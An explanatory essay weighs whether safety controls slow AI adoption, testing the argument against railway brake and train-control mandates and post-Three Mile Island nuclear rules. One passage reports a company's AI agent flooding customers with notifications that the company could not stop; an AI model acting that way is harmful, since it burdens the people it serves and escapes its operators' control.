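# Do safety controls slow AI adoption? The competitive argument and the record of earlier automation industries

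## The argument, and what would show it right or wrong

Engineers limit automated machines so that a fault, a misuse or a bad decision does less damage. Trains, reactors, factory robots, trading systems and airliners all work under such limits, and in most of those industries the limits followed a disaster. Companies and governments are now arguing over how far to limit artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. The question is a practical one for AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps using tools such as files, databases or payment systems. A common objection is that safety controls delay a product or make it less useful, so the company loses the market to rivals with fewer controls. This competitive argument is a factual claim that could be true of one industry and false of another, and the older industries have left a long record to check it against.

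Members of the Trump administration have made the argument repeatedly. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). He also said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator's *Read*). David Sacks, the White House "AI czar", said, "We've got to let the private sector cook" (R Street Institute, *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*). In July, the White House called for the private sector to be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In December, President Donald Trump declared in an executive order that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework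 for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

He was still saying so at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November 2026, where he opposed "anything to control and stifle" AI. He also opposed "globalist" regulation according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), but "robust" regulation according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, which is a large difference. In both accounts, he also said that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful managing.

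Industry had already used the argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed documentation and review duties on developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI (2024), the maker of ChatGPT, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Fortune (2024) reported a broader complaint that burdensome requirements and fines in California would stifle the country's global competitiveness. Eight Democratic members of Congress made a similar argument in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes OpenAI's stance as one of convenience. It says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety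 provision. The reversal is a reason to suspect the motive, but the argument could still be correct.

### Five premises

In its strongest form the argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. A control takes time or money to build, or it makes the product less useful.
2. Customers notice, and some of them buy elsewhere.
3. Rivals do not bear the same burden.
4. Lost ground is hard to regain.
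5. The firm does not recover the cost through fewer accidents or greater trust.

If they are, the careful firm loses business to the careless one, even if nobody is greedy or reckless. The public ends up using the careless firm's product, so the control fails even as a safety measure.

Hardly anyone disputes that safety controls impose a compliance cost, meaning the money and time a firm spends on meeting a requirement, including any delay. Part of this cost is fixed, so it weighs most on small firms. Marar (2026) makes this point on behalf of "little tech" in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, and Vance made a similar one in Paris when he said that restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents. The size of the cost is much less certain. Marar, a scholar at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, gives an estimate of $55 billion for complying with California's consumer privacy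 law, spread over between 15,643 and 570,066 businesses. The average is about $3.5 million per business using the lower count and a little under $100,000 using the higher one.

Customers can take their business away from a careful firm only if they have alternatives, and in AI they do. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites Fortune and the measurement company Larridin as reporting that several Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models, and that companies such as Airbnb and Siemens have been experimenting with Chinese models. Some buyers are therefore willing to consider alternatives, but they are drawn by price and the freedom to download a model and adapt it. They might not switch just to avoid a permission prompt.

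People who reply that safeguards help sales are denying the last premise. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has called for outside testing of American models and for enforceable standards, partly because he believes safeguards can be, in a reporter's paraphrase of his speech, a "key differentiator" between the United States and competitors such as China and Russia (CyberScoop, *Investing in safe, secure AI is key to U.S. dominance*). His aim is fairly close to the administration's. He wants American AI infrastructure "to be adopted by other countries" (Axios, *Sen. Mark Kelly*, 2026). Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, argued that American rules are too weak for American AI to win broad adoption in places such as Europe, where standards are often higher (CyberScoop, *Critics warn America’s ‘move fast’ AI strategy*).

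One concrete case supports them. After users of Grok, the AI tool of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated millions of sexualised images of real people without consent, regulators in several jurisdictions opened investigations and multiple countries threatened to ban or restrict it. This shows that a missing safeguard can put a company's access to a market at risk. But Kelly's claim also requires that a safeguard win customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and for that he and Daniel offered their judgement rather than sales figures.

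Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a policy institute, makes the opposite forecast about one particular safeguard. In *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?*, he writes that a "kill switch" in American AI could make foreign customers wary by signaling that Washington might shut off their access at any time. He and Kelly could both be right, because buyers may well pay for a limit that protects them but avoid one that somebody else can use against them.

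### Firms and countries

The argument has two versions, one about firms and one about countries, and speakers switch between them. In the firm version, a company that adopts a unilateral control, meaning one its rivals do not adopt, loses customers to them. A common mandate, which binds all competitors in a market at the same time, removes most of that disadvantage. In the country version, the rivals are in China, and no legislature can bind both sides.

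Much of what companies say fits the firm version. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI asked for federal rules in place of state ones. In his order of December 2025, Trump complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and called for a minimally burdensome national standard, objecting to uneven rules as much as to strict ones. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Wiener answered the threat that companies would leave by pointing out that his bill covered every company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so moving would not have exempted them. A company could still have avoided the rule by withholding its models from Californians, a risk OpenAI also raised in its letter, but it would then have given up that market.

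By the summer of 2026, some people inside the companies were asking for restraint, provided that everyone exercised it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a standard problem in game theory. Each player does better by racing whatever the others do, so they all race, even though they would all prefer that everyone slow down. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count this pressure among the things that make every other AI risk worse, because it pushes developers to deploy before they have tested enough and because failures of coordination block action even when everyone agrees on the problem. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI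 and Google backed a coordinated slowdown in September, while Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving.

Trump's objection was about China. Kumari quotes him, via Reuters, as saying "Whoever wins AI wins." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts part of this argument. In Kumari's summary of his position, democratic countries can slow their companies down only as far as their lead over China allows, and beyond that point Chinese projects could move ahead. The disagreement is then about how long the lead is and how much of it a slowdown would use up.

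ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The leading American labs have roughly sixteen times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of about thirteen months. The article attributes the difference to what it calls drafting, after the cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models (a technique called distillation), buy older training data cheaply and adopt methods that others have already shown to work.

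The effect of a slowdown depends on its form. Limiting American labs' computing power would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it. Requiring six extra months of safety testing before release would let American labs keep building, while denying Chinese labs about six months of new models to learn from. The true gap might therefore hardly change, and the revenue American labs lost would not necessarily go to Chinese labs.

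These numbers are rough. The figure for distillation rests on scarce evidence, and the effect of a release delay depends on drafting continuing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, delaying a release will slow Chinese labs less, but those labs will also be further behind to begin with. A lead in capability also doesn't necessarily bring a larger share of the market. Even so, the estimate counts against the premise that lost ground is hard to regain. Labs with a sixteenth of the computing power have not overtaken the leaders, but they have stayed within about seven months of them, largely because following takes fewer resources than leading.

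### Limits, licences and bans

The word "control" covers measures with very different costs. An authority control is an engineered limit on what an automated system may do, how far it may go or when it needs approval, enforced by something outside the system's own judgement. A cash machine, for example, pays out up to a daily limit, and a customer who wants more has to ask bank staff. The bank's central computer holds the limit, so a fault in the machine cannot raise it. "Guardrail", the more common term in AI, is looser and covers any safeguard on a model or product, including refusals, filters, permissions and monitoring.

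Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director who now runs an advisory firm, described a case where such a limit was missing. According to CyberScoop, a company she advised had an AI agent that was upsetting customers by flooding them with notifications. The company could not stop the agent because that would have cut off a critical capability. A daily cap on messages per customer, enforced by the system that sends them, would have been an authority control. It would probably have cost little, and the agent could have kept working.

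A licensing delay keeps the whole product off the market until an official approves it, so the company loses whatever the product would have earned during the wait. A ban eliminates all sales for as long as it lasts. An engineered limit still allows sales, but the product may arrive somewhat later or be somewhat less capable than it would have been.

People on both sides use evidence about one of these measures to argue about another. Castro groups pauses in research, moratoriums on data centres and held-back releases as things that would make AI harder to deploy. They would, but that doesn't show what a spending cap on an AI agent would do. Marar reports that 33% fewer new apps entered the European market than expected after the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Vance used the same law in Paris as a warning about AI rules. That is a real loss,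 and it is measured against an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which is true of few claims in this debate. But the GDPR governs personal data, not what a machine may do, and a count of missing apps leaves out whatever harm the law prevented. It is as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a cheap device that saved lives in a factory as good evidence for a two-year wait for a licence.

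### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show which facts matter most. Suppose a safety control costs a company $25 million, including engineering and profit lost to delay. The control cuts the annual chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage from 5% to 1%. On average, it prevents 4% of $1 billion, or $40 million, of damage a year.

How much of that the company saves depends on its internalised loss, the share of an accident's harm that the responsible company pays for. The number of years it needs to recover its money is the cost divided by (share × fall in the yearly chance of an accident × damage).

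| Share of the damage that the firm bears | Yearly saving to the firm | Time to recover $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40 million | 7½ months |
| 25% | $10 million | 2½ years |
| 10% | $4 million | 6¼ years |

The total benefit to everyone is $40 million a year in every row. A manager who has to show results within two years would build the control in the first row and drop it in the others.

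Firms often bear much less than the full cost of an accident. A company worth $250 million cannot pay for more than a quarter of a $1 billion accident out of its own assets, whatever a court decides. Victims may also be unable to trace the harm to its source. Legislators can change how much firms have to pay. The AI Now Institute points to SB 813, a later California bill that would let AI firms certify their own models as safe and use the certificate to protect themselves from civil claims. It also cites the European Union's decision to scrap its planned AI Liability Directive. Stewart Gloster expects, without enthusiasm, that American courts will settle who pays one lawsuit at a time.

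Now suppose that the control irritates some customers, and that rivals without it pick up business worth $15 million a year in profit. The firm that bears a quarter of the damage now loses $5 million a year by using the control and never recovers the $25 million, so under these numbers the competitive argument is correct. The firm would have to bear more than 37.5% of the damage before the control added anything to its annual profit.

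Either of two changes in the law would make the argument wrong. Under a common mandate, rivals' products would be equally irritating, so the firm would no longer lose the $15 million and would again recover its cost in two and a half years. Under full liability, the firm would save $40 million a year and lose $15 million, so it would recover its cost in one year, even against careless rivals.

The example has so far left out some drawbacks of a mandate. A competitor a tenth of the size, whose worst accident would do $100 million of damage, would still have to spend the same $25 million on the control. It would need more than six years to recover the money even if it bore all the harm. Some firms like that will close or never start, and here Marar and Vance have a point about incumbents. Some customers may also stop using the product instead of changing supplier, and a mandate would not bring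 them back.

### What evidence can settle

Testing the argument requires knowing what would have happened to the same industry without the control, which nobody can observe. A single firm's record is nearly useless as a substitute, because most firms without the control will go years without an accident and seem to have been right to skip it. In the invented example, a company without the control has an 86% chance of getting through three years with no accident, and a company with it has a 97% chance.

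Comparing a whole industry before and after a rule is better, but rules tend to follow disasters, and a disaster frightens customers by itself. If sales fall afterwards, the rule or the disaster could be the cause, and if they rise, demand may have been growing anyway. The most useful cases are natural experiments, such as a rule taking effect on a set date, where researchers can compare the firms or places it affected with those it didn't.

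The choice of industries also introduces bias, because a list of those that adopted controls and survived, such as railways and airlines, will make controls look harmless. The list should include industries that did badly. Passenger airships never recovered from the Hindenburg fire of 1937, but an accident caused their decline, not regulation. Regulation did hurt supersonic airliners. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over its land, which closed those routes to Concorde three years before it entered service. But this was a ban rather than an engineered limit, and that distinction matters here too.

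Harm to one firm and harm to an industry also need separate measures. A company can lose customers to a rival while the industry sells as much as ever, which hurts the company's shareholders but barely affects the public. An industry can also shrink while every firm in it keeps its share, because buyers have switched to a different technology. A mandate that applies to every firm cannot prevent that and may cause it. One company's accident can harm the rest of its industry by making customers distrust its competitors or by bringing stricter rules for all of them. A firm that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate how much a control benefits its industry.

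For each industry, the facts to establish are what the control was, what it cost, who paid, and what happened to accidents, output and market position. The competitive argument is right about a case if a firm or country that adopted a control alone lost business to one that did not, failed to win it back, and saved less through safety than it lost. It is wrong if any of these conditions is not met. Where everyone had to adopt the control together, the record can show whether the industry as a whole lost out, but not what would have happened to a firm that went first. The older cases are a better guide to engineered limits than to delays, because a railway that waited a year lost much less of its lead than would an AI developer whose nearest followers are months behind.

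## Railways: air brakes in 1893 and positive train control in 2008

Congress has twice required American railroads to install new safety equipment across their main networks. In 1893 it mandated power brakes and automatic couplers, which join one car to the next. In 2008 it mandated positive train control (PTC), which stops a train before it passes a red signal or exceeds a speed limit. Both mandates applied across the industry, and the railroads objected to the cost each time. Their objection to the 1893 mandate proved wrong, but their objection to PTC has so far been mostly right.

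### Brakemen and couplers

On most freight trains of the 1870s and 1880s, the engineer (train driver) had no way to brake the cars. Brakemen rode on the roofs and climbed from car to car, turning a hand wheel on each. A wheel that stuck and then suddenly came free could throw a man down between the moving cars, according to 10-4 Magazine, a trucking magazine. To join two cars, a brakeman stood between them as they rolled together and dropped a pin through an iron link, and he could lose a finger or his life if he was slow.

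McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, quotes figures from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), then the federal railroad regulator. In 1893, one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died. Coupling accounted for 44% of the casualties. People often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he was missing, and makers of artificial limbs aimed advertisements at railroad workers.

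The railroads paid very little for these accidents. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, explains that courts usually denied a claim if the employer could show that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow employee had caused the accident or that the victim was partly at fault. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of fatal accidents led to any compensation, which averaged half a year's pay. A death cost a railroad perhaps $200, so the 310 coupling deaths of 1893 cost the entire industry about $62,000. Managers therefore had almost no financial reason to buy new equipment for safety alone.

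George Westinghouse's first air brake, patented in 1869, used a pump on the locomotive to send compressed air through hoses to the cars, where it applied the brakes (ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, describes the design). A burst hose left the train without brakes. In his later automatic brake, compressed air holds the brakes off and a drop in pressure applies them, as the Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* explains. If a train breaks in two, the hose separates, the air escapes and both halves stop.

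Early air brakes suited passenger trains. Aldrich writes that Westinghouse modified the brake in about 1887 to work on long freight trains, and that at roughly the same time Ely Janney developed an automatic coupler that locked when two cars met.

### The 1893 law and its deadline

Through the 1880s the railroads generally opposed safety laws, mostly because they expected them to be expensive and to make operations less efficient. But states were passing their own laws, and a train that crossed several states might have to meet conflicting requirements. The railroads' association eventually supported a federal law to get one standard, according to *This Day in Labor History* (2022). The American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Transportation Safety Regulations* (2024) describes this as a common pattern in transport, where a single federal rulebook is convenient enough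 to overcome an industry's usual opposition. AI companies use the same reasoning when they complain about a patchwork of state laws.

The Safety Appliance Act (U.S. Congress, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*) gave railroads until 1 January 1898 to equip every interstate train with enough power-braked cars for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen. By the same date, every car needed couplers that locked on impact and could be released without anyone going between the cars. The penalty was $100 for each violation.

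Two less conspicuous clauses of the 1893 law bear on the competitive argument. One let a railroad that had fitted enough of its own cars with air brakes refuse unequipped cars from connecting lines. Freight cars travelled all over the network, and an air brake is of limited use if the next car has no air hose to connect to. A railroad that bought the equipment alone therefore paid the full price for part of the benefit, and the mandate removed that disadvantage. The other clause provided that a worker hurt by illegal equipment had not accepted the risk, even if he knew about the equipment and stayed in the job. This took away one of the employers' standard defences, so they bore more of the losses from injuries.

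The law also let the ICC extend the deadline for good cause. The ICC did so at the railroads' request, and the law was fully implemented on 1 August 1900, two years and seven months after the original deadline. A second law in 1903 closed a loophole about which cars counted as interstate traffic and required power brakes on half the cars in each train. The ICC raised that share to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910.

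### Fewer injuries, but how much was the law?

The trade paper *Railway Age Gazette* published casualty figures for coupling and uncoupling, which McDonald reprints. The rates below follow from his numbers.

| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed | Injured | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 49 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 29 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 28 |
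| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 11 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 11 |

Between 1893 and 1908 the injury rate fell by 77% and the death rate by 59%. The *Gazette* thought that better reporting of accidents hid some of the improvement in the later years.

The law was not responsible for all of this. Aldrich dates the railroads' adoption of the equipment to 1888, five years before the Act, and says they wanted it for productivity as well as safety. By 1891, according to historical notes on a Stanford University website, 75 to 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars already had air brakes. About a quarter of all railroad equipment had automatic couplers when the Act passed. More than half of the fall in deaths came before the original deadline, although some of that may have resulted from early compliance, and a depression had also reduced the number of men at work.

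The timing of the injuries is better evidence for the law's effect. The injury rate hardly changed between 1897 and 1899, then fell by 60% in the two years around the final deadline. Gradual voluntary adoption would not normally produce a drop like that. Railroads that had put off the expense seem to have complied only when they had to, so the law probably made them adopt the equipment years sooner than they would have on their own.

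Between 1889 and 1901, coupling deaths per thousand trainmen fell by 55% in the United States. Aldrich's figures for Britain, where the American law did not apply, show a 21% fall over the same period. This rough comparison suggests that general improvements in railway safety could explain some of the American decline, but probably not most of it. It does not show how much of the rest came from voluntary action by the railroads.

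Trainmen's death rate from all causes fell from 8.52 per thousand in 1889 to 6.45 in 1895, then rose to 7.35 in 1901, even though deaths from coupling and braking kept falling. The rate from other causes rose from about 2.8 to 4.5 per thousand between 1895 and 1901. Traffic had recovered from the depression by then, and Aldrich observes of a later period that safety worsened in booms, when railroads worked to the limit and hired new men. The railroads may also have used some of their new braking power to run trains harder, trading part of the safety gain for output.

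The equipment made higher output possible. With air brakes, one engineer could stop the whole train from his cab, so a railroad could run longer and heavier trains at higher speeds without putting more brakemen on the roofs. Aldrich counts higher productivity among the equipment's benefits to the railroads, and Schweitzer Online's summary of his history of railroad accidents, *Death Rode the Rails*, describes carriers developing technology that improved both productivity and safety. The number of trainmen rose by 57% between 1893 and 1908. A growing economy explains much of that increase, but the railroads would not have hired on that scale if the mandate had seriously hurt them.

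### Chatsworth and the second mandate

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a Union Pacific freight train, killing 25 people and injuring 102. The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law on 16 October, less than five weeks after the crash. It required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

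As early as 1922, the ICC had ordered the larger railroads to fit an early form of automatic train control to at least one passenger line each. By 1930 they had spent $26 million equipping more than 15,000 miles of track, with almost no effect on the accident record, and during the Depression many railroads got permission to cut the system back. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, first recommended PTC after a collision in 1969. According to the magazine *Trains* (2021), the NTSB later investigated 154 accidents that PTC could have prevented, in which 305 people died.

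Modern PTC is an authority control in the strict sense. A computer on the locomotive continuously calculates the train's stopping distance from its speed and weight and the slope and curve of the track. The system warns the engineer if the train is about to break a limit, and applies the brakes if the engineer doesn't respond in time. Nobody can cancel the braking, and the brakes won't release until the train has stopped completely, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026).

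The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, had supported positive train control for years but had reservations about an immediate mandate, as it recalled in *Positive Train Control Systems* (2012). Congress imposed one anyway after a disaster. Jerry Ellig, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, found no analysis of costs, benefits or alternatives in the law's hearings and committee reports.

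### Five years late

According to *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the railroads had to develop more than 20 major components, fit them to thousands of locomotives and make one company's trains work on another company's track. By the end of 2012 they had spent $2.8 billion and fully equipped less than 1% of the locomotives that needed upgrading. Three of the four largest freight railroads told GAO that they would finish in 2017 or later. Commuter lines were further behind, because most had to wait for the freight railroads or Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, to equip the track they shared. Officials from the railroads and the Federal Railroad Administration also warned that systems rushed into service without enough testing might be unreliable.

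Representatives of one railroad told GAO that extensions would unfairly penalise companies that met the original deadline. This is a small example of the competitive argument. A mandate treats competitors equally only while the deadline holds, because each extension lets slower firms delay spending that compliant firms have already made.

NASA's *Positive Train Control Study* (2021) reports that Congress extended the deadline for positive train control twice, finally to 31 December 2020. The Federal Railroad Administration announced full implementation two days before that deadline, according to METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020). The system then covered 57,536 route-miles.

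### Twenty dollars of cost for each dollar of safety

Before the work began, the FRA estimated that PTC would cost $13.2 billion over 20 years and produce $674 million in safety benefits. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) gives both figures at a 3% discount rate, which reduces the value of a future dollar by about 3% for each year of delay. At a 7% rate, the estimates are $9.5 billion and $440 million. The cost is about 20 times the benefit at the lower rate and 22 times at the higher one. The ratio is larger at the higher rate because much of the cost comes early, while the benefits are spread over the whole period.

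GAO had little confidence in the precise figures, some of which rested on data up to ten years old, but agreed that costs probably exceeded benefits. Regulators' cost forecasts can be badly wrong, but a twentyfold error would be extraordinary. A simple calculation also supports the FRA. From 2003 to 2012, train accidents killed about ten people a year in the United States. If PTC prevented all of those deaths for 20 years, it would save 200 lives, at $66 million each. This leaves out injuries and damage, but it also counts many accidents that PTC can't prevent. Some 95% of rail-related deaths happen at road crossings or involve trespassers, and PTC is not designed to prevent either.

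The dispute was over what other benefits the railroads might get from their spending. The Federal Railroad Administration's *An Examination of the Costs and Business Benefits* (1997) covered possible business benefits such as fuel savings, better use of equipment and more reliable service. The agency left them out of its 2010 totals because it was too uncertain whether or when they would occur.

According to a study commissioned by the Chlorine Institute, which represents chlorine producers and shippers, the rule understated the benefits by more than $12 billion (Progressive Railroading, *Chlorine Institute to FRA*, 2010). Adding that to the FRA's estimate would bring benefits roughly level with costs. The railroads' trade association responded with a study by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which estimated business benefits of at most $413 million over 20 years and found no gain in line capacity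 or network speed. Even at that upper estimate, the association said, costs were 11 times benefits (Progressive Railroading, 2010).

The Institute and the railroads had opposing financial interests. Chlorine was one of the cargoes that made a line subject to the mandate, and Progressive Railroading (2010) reported in May that the Institute feared the rule's low estimate of benefits would let railroads pass much of the cost to chemical shippers.

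The railroads' position is more convincing. In *Positive Train Control*, a critique of the FRA's analysis, the Mercatus Center asks why a rule was necessary if railroads expected substantial profits from PTC. The FRA answered that the capital cost had held them back. That could be true of a small railroad, but the four largest could have raised the money for an investment that would pay for itself. The question is less relevant to benefits for customers and the public, such as safer roads if freight moves from trucks to trains, because a railroad would not count them. Some of the $12 billion may be real benefits of this kind, but they would not show up in the accounts of the companies paying for PTC.

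One freight railroad told GAO that it was saving 4 to 6% of its fuel with software that calculates the most efficient speed, and that adding PTC data might save another 1 to 2%. Other railroads were also interested in such gains, but said they would need further investment and that some were possible without PTC.

### Collisions, delays and profits

PTC prevents collisions. The last fatal accidents that it would have prevented happened in 2018, according to FRA data in *Trains*. But most of the decline in collisions came before the system was running. Railroads had 244 main-line collisions in 1975, 79 in 2005 and 19 in 2015, when most of them had just missed the first PTC deadline. They had four in 2020, when the pandemic also reduced traffic. Ronald Batory, who then headed the FRA, credited the earlier progress to better training and certification of engineers, more disciplined operations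 and smaller crews, among other things. According to Hagley's summary of Aldrich's *Back on Track*, economic deregulation also left the railroads with enough money to repair bad track and deal with other hazards, while federal safety oversight drew attention to these problems.

A safety system that stops trains will sometimes stop them unnecessarily. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) found in the FRA-sponsored *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* that unnecessary stops and slowdowns can significantly disrupt operations. Brod and Alexander report in *Positive Train Control Communication Failures and Their Impacts* that communication failures are increasing delays. Since nobody can override the brakes, a false alarm stops the train, and trains behind it may have to wait. The FRA's $13.2 billion estimate covered equipment, installation,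 administration and maintenance, so the cost of these delays would be additional.

It is hard to find the effect of any of this in the industry's results. Freight volumes ended the 2010s lower than they began, largely because power stations were burning less coal, but the big freight railroads remained very profitable. They ran longer trains to save labour and fuel, and the number of railroad workers fell by 28% between 2011 and 2021, according to the National Academies' *Why Experts Are Calling on Congress and Agencies to Improve Rail Safety*. Without PTC they would presumably have had several billion dollars more to invest or pay to shareholders. The industry was profitable enough to afford the mandate, but that does not show that the mandate paid for itself.

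### Why the results differed

The two mandates addressed very different levels of danger. In 1889, coupling and braking killed about five of every thousand trainmen. By 2008, railroads had already removed most of the collision risk by other means, and positive train control was meant to reduce the risk that remained.

The two technologies also affected output differently. Before the air brake, stopping a long freight train required men on the car roofs, which limited the train's length and speed. The air brake relaxed that limit by letting the engineer brake the whole train, a benefit that didn't depend on preventing accidents. PTC instead restricts what the engineer can do. Because engineers obey the signals nearly all the time, it rarely needs to intervene, and it may sometimes stop a train that was running safely.

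PTC might have done more for output in another form. When Amtrak was upgrading its line between Washington and Boston for high-speed trains in 1998, the FRA told it to install an early version on some sections, so the control there came as part of a faster service. GAO also describes a standalone kind of PTC that puts the signal information on board the locomotive and makes the existing signals unnecessary, which could save the expense of maintaining two systems. Almost all railroads instead chose the overlay kind, which works on top of the existing signals. With a deadline to meet and many of the parts still in development, they had good reason not to replace their signals as well.

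The PTC mandate applied to all the large railroads, so none of them could undercut another for long by going without PTC. But they also competed for freight with trucking companies, which did not have to buy the system. In 1893 the railroads had no such rival for long-distance freight on land.

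## Nuclear reactors after Three Mile Island

People who argue that safety rules can cripple an industry often cite American nuclear power. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, tightened its rules, and the cost of unfinished plants soared. Ted Nordhaus writes in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that these costs "went through the roof" and that the United States stopped building nuclear plants as a result. The rise in costs is well documented, but the claim that it stopped construction is doubtful because electricity companies placed their last orders of that era in 1978, before the accident.

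### The accident

A reactor's core produces heat through a chain reaction. Control rods stop the reaction by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep it going. The automatic shutdown system drops the rods into the core when instruments detect a dangerous condition. In reactors like the one at Three Mile Island, electromagnets hold the rods up, so they also drop if the power fails, much as a train's automatic brake comes on if its hose bursts. The system is an authority control because it acts without waiting for an operator's approval.

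The automatic shutdown worked at Three Mile Island when the pumps feeding the plant's steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m. on 28 March, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. But a reactor core keeps producing some heat after shutdown, so it still needs cooling water. A relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure stuck open, while control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

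Emergency pumps were replacing the lost water. The operators, who did not know about the leak, feared that the pumps would overfill part of the system, so they cut back the flow. The core overheated and partly melted. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the accident would have been minor. Unlike a train's engineer, who cannot cancel the braking of positive train control, they could override the emergency cooling, and they did so because their instruments were misleading.

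About two million people near the plant received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and investigators detected no effect on health. The NRC still required companies to install more reliable valves and better control-room instruments, retrain operators and rehearse emergencies, and it stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. These requirements applied to plants already running as well as those under construction.

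### Rules that changed during construction

At the time, a company could start building a plant based on a basic safety analysis, without a complete design, and apply for a separate operating licence once the plant was finished. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), a review from a policy think tank, explains that this arrangement was one reason unfinished plants had to meet new rules as they appeared. The number of federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

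Changing a drawing costs much less than changing a building. If a pipe has to run through a beam that is already installed, workers may have to cut or reinforce the beam, or engineers may have to redesign the piping while other crews wait. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, even a simple clash between two parts required an engineer's evaluation, a new drawing and an approval before anyone could fix it. The plant had thousands of these changes, and each took days or weeks.

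IFP cites a 1980 study in which workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week to shortages of materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and waiting for other crews, and 5¾ hours to redoing work. New rules can cause all of these problems, but so can bad management, which seems the more likely cause of a tool shortage.

Some of the rules corrected serious mistakes. Nobody had considered earthquakes in reactor design until a company proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault. Engineers had also thought a meltdown extremely unlikely, but one happened at Three Mile Island after the industry had been operating for a fairly short time.

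### What the cost studies found

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built worldwide. They used overnight cost, which excludes interest. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their results. American plants under construction at the time of the accident became much more expensive and took much longer to build, while most other countries had milder increases. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

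Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, disputed that conclusion. They pointed out that costs rose in almost every country from the 1970s onwards, and that the evidence for the one exception, South Korea, came from unaudited figures supplied by its own nuclear utility. They also objected that the data were unavailable for checking. The data can now be downloaded from the Breakthrough Institute's website, but this does not address the lack of an audit.

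Their main criticism was that overnight cost leaves out interest, which matters a great deal for a project lasting ten years or more. They are right, but the omission understates the cost of safety rules, because it excludes the extra interest when a new rule delays a plant. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs through both new requirements and longer construction. They deny only that it was the main reason for the industry's decline.

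Nuclear plant costs were rising steeply before the Three Mile Island accident, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology. In 1982 dollars and excluding interest, a typical plant cost $430 per kilowatt of capacity in 1971 and $1,020 in 1978, an increase of 137%. The median for plants due between 1983 and 1987 was $1,725, a further increase of 69%. The early rise is evidence against blaming the accident, but not against blaming regulation, because regulators were adding rules quickly throughout the 1970s.

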